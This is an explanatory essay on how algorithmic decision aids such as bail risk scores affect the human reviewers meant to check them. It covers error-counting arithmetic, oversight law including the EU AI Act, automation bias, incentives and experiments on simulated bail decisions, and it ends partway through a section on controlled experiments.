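# How AI systems change the decisions of the people who are meant to check them

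## The human reviewer as a safeguard

A judge at a bail hearing decides whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. In many American courts, the judge is given a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested for a new offence before trial. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known instruments, calculates these scores from nine factors, including the defendant's age and criminal record. The judge reads the score and the recommendation that comes with it, but doesn't have to follow the recommendation when deciding whether to release the defendant, set conditions or order detention.

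A system like the PSA is a decision aid. It gives a score, a recommendation or a draft to a person, the reviewer, who makes the final decision to accept, correct or reject it. Police officers use decision aids to propose a name for a face on camera, child welfare staff use them to screen reports of neglect, and benefits offices use them to work out who is eligible. When asked about mistakes, the agency or the vendor often answers that a human being makes the decision. The reviewer is then a safeguard, someone people rely on to stop errors before they do harm.

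Risk scores are useful, but they make plenty of errors for a reviewer to catch. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, cites a survey by Desmarais and colleagues of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA. The instruments scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the "area under the curve", a standard measure of how well a score ranks people, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect ranking. Roughly, this means that if we pick at random one defendant who went on to offend or abscond and one who did not, the score puts them in the right order about two times in three.

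Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe what a judge could add to a system's prediction. The system predicts from recorded facts, X. The judge sees X too, but also things that nobody recorded, U, such as a show of remorse or a gang tattoo. If U is informative, the judge can spot cases that the system gets wrong. But the judge is also influenced by noise, ε, such as the defendant's manner, the judge's own tiredness, or how much the latest charge stands out. The judge may find it hard to tell U from ε. The hope behind human review is that judges will override the system mostly because of U.

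### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose a decision aid recommends either release or detention in 1,000 bail cases and is wrong in 100 of them. A reviewer who departs from a recommendation overrides it. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects the error. A false override is an override of a right recommendation, which creates an error. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects.

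If an attentive judge catches 60 of the system's 100 errors but wrongly overrides 45 of its 900 right answers, 40 of the original errors remain and the judge adds 45, for a total of 85. That is 15 fewer than the system makes alone, a smaller improvement than a 60 per cent catch rate might suggest. If the judge becomes deferential and catches only 20 errors, with as many false overrides as before, the total rises to 125, which is 25 more than if the court had followed every recommendation.

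A more discerning colleague overrides as often as the deferential judge, 65 times, but 60 of those overrides are right and 5 are wrong, which leaves 45 errors.

| Who decides | Errors caught | False overrides | All overrides | Agreement rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 100 |
| Attentive judge | 60 | 45 | 105 | 89.5% | 85 |
| Deferential judge | 20 | 45 | 65 | 93.5% | 125 |
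| Discerning judge | 60 | 5 | 65 | 93.5% | 45 |

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the recommendation. It is the easiest figure for an agency to collect, since it needs only two columns of a database, but it cannot show whether the safeguard works. The deferential judge and the discerning judge agree with the system equally often, yet the deferential judge leaves nearly three times as many errors. An agency can tell them apart only if it knows which recommendations were wrong.

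A reviewer reduces errors only by correcting more wrong answers than the number of right answers they overturn. If the system gives nine right answers for every wrong one, the reviewer must therefore catch wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they overturn right ones. If the system improves until it errs in only 10 cases of 1,000, that multiple rises to 99. The attentive judge, with unchanged habits, would then catch 6 of the 10 errors but add about 50 new ones. A reviewer can thus go from reducing errors to increasing them just because the system improved.

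Researchers can compare three arrangements: the person alone, the system alone, and the person with the system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the literature in a similar way, by how well the tool predicts, how it compares with an unaided judge, and what happens when judges receive its output as advice. They stress that answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose the deferential judge would have decided 150 of the 1,000 cases wrongly without the score. A researcher who compares the judge's decisions with and without the score will find that it reduces errors from 150 to 125. A researcher who compares the judge using the score with the system alone will find that the judge makes 125 errors and the system 100. Both findings are correct, but the first bears on whether a court should adopt the decision aid, and the second on whether the judge is working as a safeguard.

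Such a table is harder to fill in for real courts. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back for trial, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss as the selective label problem. The outcome data therefore cannot show when a judge was wrong to override the tool and detain someone. The table also counts all errors equally, although jailing someone who would have caused no trouble is a different wrong from releasing someone who goes on to hurt a person. How to weigh the two is a normative choice, not an empirical one, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say of the cut-off between high and low risk.

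### How far the law relies on the reviewer

Legislators, courts and vendors have all relied on the human reviewer, in different words. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance papers, manuals and rulings that set out what role a person should have when a government uses an algorithm, and sorts them by their central principle. Green searched recent legislation, the academic literature and the news, and ten of the documents concern American risk tools for criminal justice and child welfare that he chose as especially controversial. Because the collection is not a random sample, the counts describe it better than they describe law worldwide, but the same few phrases appear in documents from several continents.

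Twenty of the documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions that a machine makes "solely" on its own. Their model is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In the wording that Green quotes, it gives people, with several exceptions, a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa followed with similar default prohibitions. Brazil, Québec and Uganda permit such decisions but attach protections. Twelve of the documents let people request human review afterwards. These rules do little for the defendant at the bail hearing, because a judge makes the order and so the decision is not solely automated.

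Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when the stakes are high. The developer of COMPAS, a commercial risk score for American courts, tells agencies to encourage staff to override the computed risk when their professional judgement differs from it. The best-known statement of the principle is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it required every score to come with a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence, finding that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

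Green thinks the court's reasoning was circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no point in showing a judge a score that may never change one. This may be a little harsh, since the court held that a score may inform certain parts of a sentence without determining it. But that distinction is hard for judges to apply, because they have to know by introspection how much a score has influenced their decision, and Green cites studies in which scores changed people's decisions without their noticing.

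The remaining seven documents ask for human input that is "meaningful". Their drafters saw that an organization could evade a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned that Article 22 still applies to a decision that a human has merely rubber-stamped. According to *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in American public benefits (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), Washington State requires meaningful human review of high-impact government decisions that use facial recognition, and Colorado has a similar rule. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three elements in them: the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree, understands how the system works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on the system's output.

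Some of this guidance also uses the agreement rate as a test. The regulators suggest that a decision should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. A rate very close to 100 per cent may deserve an inspector's attention, but the rate fails as a measure of meaningful review for the reason already given. The test can also give perverse results, because the reviewer of a system that never erred should agree with it every time. A caseworker who knows that a supervisor watches the rate can lower it by overriding the system at random.

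American law has an older provision for human review. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that constitutional and statutory due process rules generally entitle a person who loses a public benefit to notice, an explanation and a hearing before a human officer, whether or not an algorithm contributed to the decision. But they write that agencies often fail to meet these duties, claimants seldom have a lawyer, and hearing officers often defer to the system whose result is being appealed.

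### Article 14 of the EU AI Act and its new dates

The most detailed of these requirements is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the firms that supply a system) must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output instead of doing one's own checking. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. If lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law may waive it in law enforcement, migration,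 border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

It is odd for a statute to require awareness of a psychological tendency, and it is not obvious how a regulator would enforce that. A reviewer who knows about automation bias may still defer to the system if she has four minutes per case and a screen that shows the recommendation first. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the clause, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer, the agency or company that uses the system, controls much of that context, including workload.

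Article 14 does not apply yet. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI" in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It delays the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III matters for courts and police because its areas include law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

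The Act applies to systems already in service on the starting date only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installs a risk score in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied to it.

The legislators said the delay was needed because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule. They did not change the wording of Article 14, but they loosened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems must still make sure that the people who oversee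 them are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) dismisses the changes as more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has mainly bought itself time. Raposo objects to overregulation, but someone who wanted stricter oversight could make the same criticism of the clause on reviewers, because the delay postpones the duty without clarifying what effective oversight consists of.

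### Can the reviewer do the job, and who takes the blame?

Green's first criticism of all these policies is that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. Even nominal human involvement satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions, and such a ban rarely affects the systems that cause public anger, because most of those already have a person at the end of the process. The right to ask for a human afterwards puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Green argues that discretion works no better, since police officers have trusted false matches and judges have overridden recommendations to release, often to the disadvantage of Black defendants. On meaningful review, he cites experiments in which explanations raised people's trust in wrong advice, and others in which training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

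The police and the judges in that account make opposite mistakes. In the arithmetic, deference cuts the number of errors caught from 60 to 20, and bad overrides are reflected in the 45. Fixing one problem may well worsen the other, because reviewers who are told to be more sceptical may catch more errors but also overturn more right answers.

Green wrote that the vast majority of the research supported his view. Four years later, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpreted the research on courts differently. They find that judges override often, that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is no good evidence of over-reliance. They base this last conclusion partly on a randomised trial with bail judges in Wisconsin. These findings are evidence against the view that judges rubber-stamp risk scores, but weaker evidence that judges are an effective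 safeguard. Frequent overriding is compatible with either 125 errors or 45, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say there is only limited evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse.

Green's other criticism is about politics and responsibility, and it would largely hold even if reviewers were good at their work. Formally requiring human review makes a faulty system look acceptable. Legislators who would never let an unreliable tool decide alone will let it advise, and there is less debate about whether to use it at all. When something then goes wrong, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame. Green's example is a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested based on a false facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the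 detective and the commanding officer. Yet the department's leaders had chosen the technology, and the same chief had said that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated far better, but objects that the people who made the larger decision faced no consequences.

Such an arrangement lets an agency promote an algorithm and also play down its role. Austria's public employment service, in another of Green's cases, described the algorithm it used to sort job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" for staff to check. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) name this practice by analogy with greenwashing. They say that developers and commentators use the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest safety without showing that the human has any effect. They also point to a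 legal incentive, since some protections in the GDPR apply only where no human takes part. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it.

Green rejects removing reviewers as a general answer to their frequent failures, even though it would leave the agency with nobody lower down to blame and, in the case of the deferential judge, would lead to fewer mistakes. There are good reasons to agree with him. An average over 1,000 ordinary cases is a poor guide to a case that nobody foresaw. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that many automated systems have no mechanism for handing strange cases to a human, though people assume they do. The EDPS gives the example of a benefits claim in which the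 income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Without a reviewer to notice the conflict, a system may process such a claim like any other.

Statistical systems are also badly placed to answer some questions, such as whether a disabled person needs a particular service, or whether a claimant who made a mistake on a form intended to deceive. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue on such grounds for keeping human review in public benefits and giving it more time, money and authority. Their evidence for its value is weaker than their argument. They write that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, but their footnote cites only Green's article, which argues nearly the reverse. Elsewhere they acknowledge that there is little research on what oversight should look like in practice.

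The reply to Green therefore depends on the reviewer. A reviewer with the time, information and authority to disagree may catch errors that nothing else would. The EDPS observes that operators often lack that authority, because they may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right. A law that requires a human decision does not determine whether a given agency's reviewers are able to disagree or tend to defer.

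Green thinks the right arrangement depends on the decision. He would let the system decide most or all cases when the decision needs little discretion and the system is trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. He would leave the system out when the decision needs a great deal of discretion and the system is poor. In cases between these two, he would have people decide without the system by default, and the agency could adopt it only after showing that its staff decide better with it and can oversee it as the policy expects.

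## Why a decision aid can change judgement

In the bail example, a judge who became deferential went from catching 60 of the system's 100 errors to catching 20. Psychologists and economists have several explanations for such a change, and an agency that relies on the wrong one will probably choose the wrong remedy. A judge who never opens the file may need more time or a different screen. Neither will much help a judge who reads the file closely but starts from the score, or one who has concluded that checking isn't worth the effort. Other researchers expect reviewers to override the system too often, or to override it for some defendants and not for others.

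### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a screening tool gives a report of child neglect a low score and the caseworker leaves it unread. A reviewer makes a commission error by following wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a police officer arrests the wrong man because a face-matching system matched him to a suspect's photo, without first asking where he was at the time of the crime.

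*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map, and had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

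On average, students without the aid missed 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. In total, they caught about 47 per cent of the aid's 12 errors, on events that the other students handled almost perfectly. Yet they did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7, because the aid helped them with the other 88 events. Someone who simply obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so the aided students barely improved on it.

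The students thought the aid could be wrong. They guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was actually right 94 per cent of the time, both in announcing events and in its instructions. Yet they still followed instructions that the gauges contradicted. They may have failed to look at the gauges, or looked and discounted what they saw.

Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. They made 18 choices, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They mostly followed whichever was more reliable. On a scale from –1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their average was 0.01. In a similar scenario about a car, the average was –0.01. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight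 task had failed to check.

That is a reasonable inference, but participants in the scenarios had no joystick to operate and could read how reliable each source was on the page. The results show that people can weigh a computer's advice against other evidence when they have both in front of them and nothing else to do. A judge with a full day of hearings may still skim the file and prefer the score.

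Researchers disagree about whether such failures to monitor a system, often called complacency, differ from automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, reports that Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that the two overlap and arise from the same processes of attention and decision-making. For someone designing a safeguard, the label matters less than whether the reviewer checked the output. Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise found that people more often trust a system too much when its output is harder to verify, which suggests that many of them check it only briefly or not at all.

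### Anchoring on the first number

Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who reads everything. From the file alone, a judge might conclude that a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of missing court. If the judge sees a score of 50 per cent before reading the same file, they may adjust downwards but stop at 40 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a displayed score. Their decisions became no more accurate, and in some conditions racial disparity in those decisions widened.

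If a score predicts better than the judge does, the judge should move towards it, perhaps all the way. Anchoring is a bias because the same evidence leads to different answers depending on what people see first. To test for it, a researcher can give two groups the same file and the same score in opposite orders, then check that both groups remember the file. If the people who saw the score first still end up closer to it, the difference is not simply due to their failing to read the file.

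### When errors become rare

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. But if the computer weighs more variables, faster, than a person can, the operator cannot retrace its decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An officer cannot recalculate a face match the way a judge can recalculate a score that uses nine factors.

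Bainbridge also cited experiments by Mackworth, published in 1950, on how long people can keep watch. Even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And the operator who must step in when something goes wrong may be out of practice. Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, since they give people so little to do. (Studies of long use have measured this loss of skill, and a later section covers them.)

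The half-hour limit doesn't transfer directly to a courtroom, where each hearing involves a different person and story. It applies better to a clerk who confirms hundreds of routine benefit calculations. The rarity of errors may matter in both settings. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of human review of AI output, cites evidence that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, which can make a more accurate system harder to verify. If this is the problem, people should catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer and as the shift goes on, even when they are trying hard.

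### When checking doesn't pay

A reviewer may also stop checking for a sensible reason, which is that checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *q* the chance that a check will catch the error, *S* the reviewer's own stake in catching it, and *c* the cost of checking. A reviewer who considers only these things will check only if

*p* × *q* × *S* > *c*

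Suppose a check takes a judge five minutes and catches 60 per cent of errors, and the complaints, appeals and guilt from an uncaught error are as bad for the judge as losing 120 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if the system errs in more than about 7 per cent of cases. The table applies this rule to 1,000 cases and, for simplicity, leaves out false overrides.

| System's error rate | Value of a check to the judge | Does the judge check? | Errors left | Stake needed to make checking pay |
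|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 minutes | Yes | 40 | 83 minutes |
| 7% | 5.04 minutes | Yes, barely | 28 | 119 minutes |
| 5% | 3.6 minutes | No | 50 | 167 minutes |
| 1% | 0.72 minutes | No | 10 | 14 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.07 minutes | No | 1 | 139 hours |

When the system's error rate falls from 7 to 5 per cent, the number of errors left rises from 28 to 50, so the court's decisions get worse even though the system has improved. At 1 per cent, only ten errors remain, even though nobody is checking. But those ten may include people in jail who should be at home, and they have much more at stake than the judge. If an error does just 100 hours of harm across everyone affected, a check at the 1 per cent rate prevents an average of 36 minutes of harm and takes five minutes. Skipping the check is still rational for the judge, but it defeats the purpose of the safeguard.

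Paperwork rules can also make checking take more time than it saves. If a judge must spend 40 minutes writing reasons for an override but can agree with a click, catching an error saves the judge 80 minutes instead of 120. At a 10 per cent error rate, the average time saved per check drops from 7.2 minutes to 4.8, which is less than the check takes.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that paying workers for accuracy can become more expensive as the AI system makes fewer errors. In its model, a worker chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into checking, at a cost *c*(*e*), and catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). If the system errs with probability *p*, the final answer is right with probability 1 – *p*(1 – *q*(*e*)). As *p* shrinks, effort makes less difference to this probability, so an employer who pays for right answers is mostly paying for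 the system's work. If pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers and the worker is risk-neutral, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. An earlier result by Bastani and Cachon is a special case of this.

More elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy, have the same problem. Yin and colleagues prove that for any payment based only on accuracy, the minimum payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer, though it may grow only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. If the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the proportional scheme's minimum rises a hundredfold, while the minimum across all accuracy-based schemes triples for a risk-neutral worker. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying workers to catch them, so that the reward for effort depends on how many errors the employer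 plants. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it.

Deference can pay even for a reviewer who is more accurate than the system. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that someone who gains γ from a right answer, loses β from a wrong one and spends effort λ on working alone should accept the advice whenever

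*P*(AI right) ≥ *P*(human right) – λ / (γ + β)

If γ and β are both 1 and λ is 0.2, a reviewer who would be right 85 per cent of the time without advice should accept advice that is right 78 per cent of the time. Holstein and colleagues then asked 180 people to classify distorted images with an AI's help. A bonus for correct independent answers reduced over-reliance when it was offered only on images where the AI was not expected to do better than the person. A fixed bonus on every image led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy.

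The experiment supports the incentive account for people who earn pennies per image. But judges draw the same salary however they rule, and some care a great deal about being right, which makes *S* large. The inequality also assumes that the reviewer knows *p*, whereas Skitka's students thought their aid was worse than it was. Still, the incentive account can be tested against failing vigilance. If a larger stake or an easier check restores the catch rate, incentives were the problem, because an operator like Bainbridge's would keep missing things however much the plant paid.

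Reviewers who are willing to check carefully can also lack the time. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

### A score for one factor

A decision aid can change a decision even when its numbers are correct. For example, a bail judge has to weigh the risk of release against the hardship of detention, which may include a lost job or children with nobody to look after them, but the aid gives the judge a score only for the risk.

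Suppose the judge rates the risk 6 out of ten and the hardship 7. With equal weights, release wins by 3.5 to 3. If the printed score makes risk more prominent and the judge gives it 60 per cent of the weight, detention wins by 3.6 to 2.8. The estimate of risk was the same both times and may have been exactly right. If so, the system made no error to catch, and the change would not affect the catch rate. Whether the judge has made a mistake depends on how much risk ought to count, which the law often leaves open.

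Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues more broadly that such systems help to define what a decision is about, as when an institution comes to treat a person's need as a predicted cost. Ji's argument is philosophical, but Green and Chen have tested in experiments how much weight people give to risk when they see a score, as the next section describes. To detect a change in that weight, researchers have to ask reviewers for their own estimate of the risk as well as a decision, because anchoring changes the estimate itself, while a change in weight affects only how reviewers use it.

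### Shared responsibility and misplaced blame

People often try less hard when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A reviewer may treat a decision aid as another member of the group. In the flight task, the students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they said this after the session, and some may have been explaining a poor performance to themselves.

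In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made as many omission and commission errors as 48 students working alone. This casts doubt on rules that rely on a second reviewer, such as the AI Act's rule on biometric matches. But the Act requires reviewers to confirm a match separately, whereas the students in each pair shared one display, and the one acting as co-pilot had multiplication problems to do.

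A reviewer who feels less responsible for a decision can still be blamed for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest to an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected, even though the operator had little control over what the system did.

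Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to judging them separately from the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Green's account of the arrest in Detroit follows the same pattern.

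Elish explains who gets blamed, but blame can also affect how reviewers decide, because they can see where it tends to fall. Reviewers who expect blame for every error they miss have more reason to check, while those who expect it mainly for overrides that go wrong have more reason to agree, because they can defend themselves by saying they followed the recommendation. At a bail hearing, the risk of blame also depends on which recommendation the judge overrides. If a judge releases someone against a recommendation and the release goes wrong, the press may report it, but if the judge detains someone against a recommendation, nobody will find out whether that was necessary. Fear of blame should therefore make judges more willing to override recommendations to release than recommendations to detain.

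### Reviewers who override too much, or unevenly

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that this is now the more pressing problem because the systems have become so good. It cites a study of lung cancer diagnosis from CT scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60 per cent of the time and an AI system 80 per cent. In studies like this, people helped by the system usually do better than people alone but worse than the system alone.

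In-Mind gives several reasons for aversion to a system's advice. Reviewers who are legally and ethically responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it, and agreeing with the system every time feels wrong. They underestimate the system even after seeing its record, and they trust a human's judgement over a machine's. Romeo and Conti add that a system's first failure can badly damage trust in it. If aversion affects their decisions, reviewers who have just seen the system fail can be expected to start overriding its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

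However, a team can do worse than its system even if its members have no aversion to machine advice, as the attentive judge did once the system erred in only 10 of 1,000 cases. To demonstrate aversion, a researcher should give people identical advice and tell some that it came from a person and others that it came from a machine.

People who are averse to a decision aid can still defer to it. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. What people say about a machine's reliability may be a poor guide to whether they will check the gauge themselves.

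Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes and ignoring it when it doesn't. Romeo and Conti describe a similar pattern, which they attribute to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports what one already believes. They say this bias affects reliance on AI most when people are sure of their own judgement and know little about the system. Suppose a court's tool recommends release for 100 white and 100 Black defendants with the same scores, and the judge follows it for 90 of the white defendants and 70 of the Black ones. The judge's overall agreement rate is 80 per cent, the same as for a judge who overrides one recommendation in five regardless of race.

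*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, which found that when risk scores were identical, judges used their discretion in racially patterned ways. Economists found this pattern only by analysing many cases together. Nobody could have seen it in a single file, because the rules did not require judges to record the reasons for these choices in a form that others could assess.

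These tendencies can appear in the same courthouse, or in the same judge on different days, and they can partly cancel out when decisions are averaged. To separate them, a study has to vary one condition at a time, or at least record more than the final decision.

| Explanation | What the reviewer does | Observation that would support it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias, from not looking | Misses unflagged problems and follows wrong advice | Errors largely disappear when the contrary evidence sits beside the advice |
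| Automation bias, from discounting | Sees contrary evidence and follows the advice anyway | Errors persist although the reviewer can recall the evidence and knows it is more reliable |
| Anchoring | Adjusts too little from the system's number | The same file and score lead to different estimates when their order changes |
| Falling vigilance | Looks, but fails to notice | The catch rate falls with time on the task and with rarer errors, even when stakes are high |
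| Incentives | Skips checks that don't repay the effort | Checking recovers when the stake rises, or when a check or an override costs less |
| Shifted weights | Gives the scored factor more influence | Estimates of risk stay the same, but decisions depend on them more |
| Diffused responsibility | Leaves the checking to the system or to colleagues | Effort falls when others share the task, though each person's penalty stays the same |
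| Fear of blame | Chooses the decision that is easier to defend | Overrides cluster on the side where mistakes stay hidden |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejects accurate advice | People reject advice from a machine that they accept from a person |
| Selective adherence | Follows advice that fits a prior belief | Override rates differ between groups with the same score and recommendation |

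## Controlled experiments with machine advice

Researchers can test whether a risk score changes decisions by giving two groups the same case files and showing the score to only one. If the groups are assigned at random and are large enough, a difference between their decisions must come from the score. Courts seldom allow this with real defendants, though bail judges in Wisconsin took part in one such trial. Most experimenters therefore pay members of the public a few dollars to judge written cases online.

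### Simulated bail hearings

Green ran three experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen of Harvard University before he wrote his criticism of oversight policies. For the first, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), they built a score from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom American courts had released before trial. The score uses five facts about a defendant, including age and prior arrests, and ranks people about as well as the PSA does, with an area under the curve of 0.67. The 554 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Only some participants saw the score.

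Because courts had released everyone in the records, Green and Chen knew what each defendant went on to do. They graded and paid for each estimate by the formula

reward = 1 – (prediction – outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 20 per cent earns 0.96 if the defendant stayed out of trouble and 0.36 if not. Participants without the score averaged 0.756 and those with it averaged 0.786, while the score alone would have earned 0.807. The score clearly helped. But only 24 per cent of the people who saw it did better than the score on their own 25 cases, and 64 per cent did worse.

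Green and Chen take this result as a reason to doubt that people can correct a score, but their participants had very little information to correct it with. They saw the recorded facts plus the defendant's race and gender, but nothing else a judge might notice in court. People with little more information than the formula uses can hardly improve on its score, so the result is a poor guide to what a judge with more information could add.

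The findings on race are more troubling. To measure how far the score pulled people's estimates, Green and Chen calculated

*I* = (*t* – *c*) / (*r* – *c*)

where *c* is the average estimate for a defendant without the score, *t* is the average with it, and *r* is the score itself. If people say 30 per cent without the score, the score is 50 per cent, and people who see it say 42 per cent, then *I* is 0.6. The actual average was 0.61. When the score was lower than people's own estimates, it pulled them down about equally for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, *I* was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones.

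Green and Chen describe this as a 25.9 per cent stronger influence, but the difference in practice was small. In these cases the score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones. The difference was not statistically significant when they compared averages for each defendant (p = 0.076), but it was when they analysed every estimate separately.

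Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30 per cent of estimates) than for white ones (22 per cent). They matched it exactly in 40.8 per cent of cases for both races, so a check of the agreement rate alone would have missed this difference. Race no longer predicted the departures from the score once Green and Chen had accounted for criminal record and similar facts. Participants seem to have counted prior arrests twice, once through the score and again on their own.

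Green and Chen (2019) report their second experiment in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In it, 1,156 participants predicted what defendants would do on bail, and 732 predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. Each made 40 predictions, either without an algorithm's score or with a score presented in one of five ways, some of which were meant as remedies. Green and Chen tested whether participants relied on the score more when it was more accurate. Participants did so in only one of the ten combinations of subject and presentation. In three, all involving defendants, they relied on it more when it was less accurate.

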